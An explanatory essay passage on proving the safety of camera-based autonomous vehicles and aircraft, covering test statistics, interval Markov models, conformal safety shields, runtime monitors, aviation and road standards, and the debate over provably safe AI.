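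Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. At 25 frames a second, a car records three million frames in 33 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they aren't independent trials.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse than American drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If developers changed the software in that time, they would need a separate argument that the earlier miles still counted.

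The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 1 per cent of three million trials took place at dusk, those 30,000 trials can rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000 at dusk. Trials held only in daytime can't establish any limit for the night.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) includes this uncertainty in the model. It uses an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition between states a range of probabilities instead of one number. In the heading table, for example, the 30.4 per cent might become 29.3 to 31.5 per cent. The model checker calculates the probability of success using the worst values within the ranges. There is 95 per cent confidence that the ranges are right. If they are, the probability that a run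 succeeds is guaranteed to be at least the calculated value.

Their main test was a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a wall, with random errors used in place of a camera. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the most distant starting point and 0.84 from the nearest one tested. In four later sets of 1,000 runs under the original conditions, every run succeeded, so the guaranteed probabilities were well below the observed success rate.

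To check whether a guarantee still holds when conditions change, the researchers also collected data in the new environment and calculated the probability that its error rates lay within the old ranges. This probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 for the four unchanged environments. It was zero for ten environments with large added errors, where success rates had fallen to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, so the method correctly detected that the old guarantee no longer applied. But the comparison left out smaller changes, such as those that often occur at the start of dusk, because the researchers couldn't clearly assign them to either group.

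The reported probability is also the median over the small regions into which the researchers divided the agent's surroundings, so the match may be much worse in some regions. Their theorem for new environments supports only the most cautious version of this probability, which uses the worst region.

In a second test, which did use a camera, a simulated car had to climb a hill while a network estimated its position from noisy pictures. The researchers proved a 99.9 per cent probability of success from some starting points, such as partway up the final slope at top speed. This model had 1,008 regions for two quantities, position and speed. With ten quantities and 30 divisions of each, it would have about 590 trillion. Peper and colleagues call this growth their most obvious limitation. Their model also draws the environment afresh at every step, so it suits random noise better than lasting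 conditions, such as an hour of low sun.

### Acting on a set of possible positions

A network can also output several possible positions and leave the controller to choose a command that is safe for all of them. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do this for a simulated version of the taxiing task. They use conformal prediction, which works as follows in its standard form:

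1. Take images with known answers that the network didn't see in training.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right answer.
3. Find a threshold q that about 95 per cent of the scores don't exceed.
4. For a new image, output every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The researchers set aside 825 of 5,500 images (15 per cent) for this purpose. For 95 per cent coverage, q is the 785th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the 825, its score is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a probability of 785/826, or about 95 per cent, of being among the lowest 785, in which case the set contains the right answer. The argument works for any network, although a poor one produces large sets.

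This guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change any probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If the 825 images show daylight and the new one shows dusk, the new score is likely to be near the top of the ranking, and the set may contain the true position only 60 per cent of the time. The threshold stays the same, so the change may not be visible in the output. Even without a shift, 95 per cent is an average over all images, and coverage in glare can be much lower.

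The shield is a program that blocks unsafe commands. It allows a command only if it is acceptable for every position in the set, so if no command qualifies, the aircraft has no permitted command. Blocking commands also changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images its camera records, so the original calibration images may no longer be representative. Scarbro and colleagues describe a way to collect new ones. They present safety at each step as a result in their abstract, but leave the proof to future work.

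A guarantee for one step would still leave much uncertainty over a whole journey. If each set contains the true position 95 per cent of the time, independently, all the sets in a 30-step journey do so only 21 per cent of the time. The researchers do prove a limit for complete journeys, but only for perfect perception and an aircraft that never gets stuck. If the shield allows a risk of at most λ for each command, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

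1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

In their strictest setting λ is 0.1, so for 30 steps the limit is 96 per cent, which rules out very little.

In the simulations, the aircraft generally failed less often when its shield used the sets instead of a single estimate. At 95 per cent coverage, it also completed more journeys in some settings. At 99 per cent and above, the sets grew so large that the aircraft often got stuck, and it completed fewer journeys than with the single-estimate shield.

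### Monitors and operating limits

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and can trigger a safer mode, such as stopping. It can test whether successive estimates are physically possible, whether an image resembles the training data, or whether two sensors agree. But the monitor has no access to the true answer, as *Science of Safe AI* points out. If glare makes the road look empty in every frame, the estimates may be consistent and still wrong. Tesla's degradation detector has the more limited task of recognising poor visibility.

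If perception fails dangerously on one journey in 10,000 and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those failures in time, the rate falls to one in 100,000. But the 90 per cent figure is also estimated from tests, so it has the same statistical limits and may not hold in new conditions. False alarms matter too, because a monitor that wrongly reports a problem in 0.1 per cent of frames would raise 90 alarms an hour at 25 frames a second.

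The value of an alarm depends on what the vehicle can do next. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for a person to take over, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. *Science of Safe AI* also records a concern that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system may run, such as dry taxiways at one airport in daylight. Restricting it makes the test data more representative, because the operator keeps the system away from conditions that the tests left out. The operator can enforce some of these limits without relying on the network, by using a clock, a rain sensor or the airport's visibility readings. But a domain described as "dry and in daylight" still includes low sun, wet patches left by cleaning, and a person in a shadow. Conditions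 can also change during a journey, so the vehicle needs enough time to leave the domain safely.

### What regulators and standards accept

Under current guidance for aviation and road vehicles, developers should provide a body of evidence but need not prove that the network is right about every image. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under it, developers should define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, estimate how well performance will carry over to new data, and test whether small changes to the input upset the output. Formal methods can contribute to this evidence. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them to consultation.

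For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise even when no component is broken, such as the sun dazzling a working camera. Manufacturers who follow it look for dangerous scenarios, known and unknown, and use analysis, simulation and driving tests to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, including how to choose training data and monitor the system after release. A manufacturer could use a perception contract in such a safety argument, but would still need evidence that the network meets the contract.

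### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want to require proofs before anyone runs any powerful AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call this the only path to controllable general AI. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible, so people should run it only on hardware and software that provably meet human requirements. They expect AI to find the proofs, which may be long and difficult, and a short, trusted program to check them.

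*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the 3-metre error limit, and the specification is that the car stops in time. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote the paper, as did Seshia, who has described specifying perception as very hard if not impossible, and Barrett, who worked on the ACAS Xu proofs.

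Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, and the physical world may not behave as the symbols do. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive the consequences of an AI's actions. Even with such rules, a prover would need precise measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can obtain for a city or a human body. He adds that a proof about a deployed machine would be of little use to others unless they could inspect the machine to check that it matched the description. He therefore doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

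Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025. She argued that the guarantees are meant to be relative to a world model, can include uncertainty, and don't require a model of the whole world. Engineers already use models this way when they calculate whether a bridge will carry its load. Her reply is convincing for tasks with few quantities and well-understood physics, such as keeping an aircraft on a taxiway once its position is known. It is less convincing for the camera, because the world model must then describe how every relevant scene looks in every light.

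AI has since become much better at finding proofs. In 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced formal proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that machines can take over much of the work. *Science of Safe AI* also names proof writing as a promising use of language models. But an olympiad problem comes with a complete statement of what to prove, whereas for a camera on a road, someone still has to supply the world model and show that it includes what the camera will encounter.

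Photorealistic models trained on pictures of real places might eventually supply part of it. Peper and colleagues consider them promising for simulating robots that use vision, but say it is still unclear whether a proof could safely rely on them.
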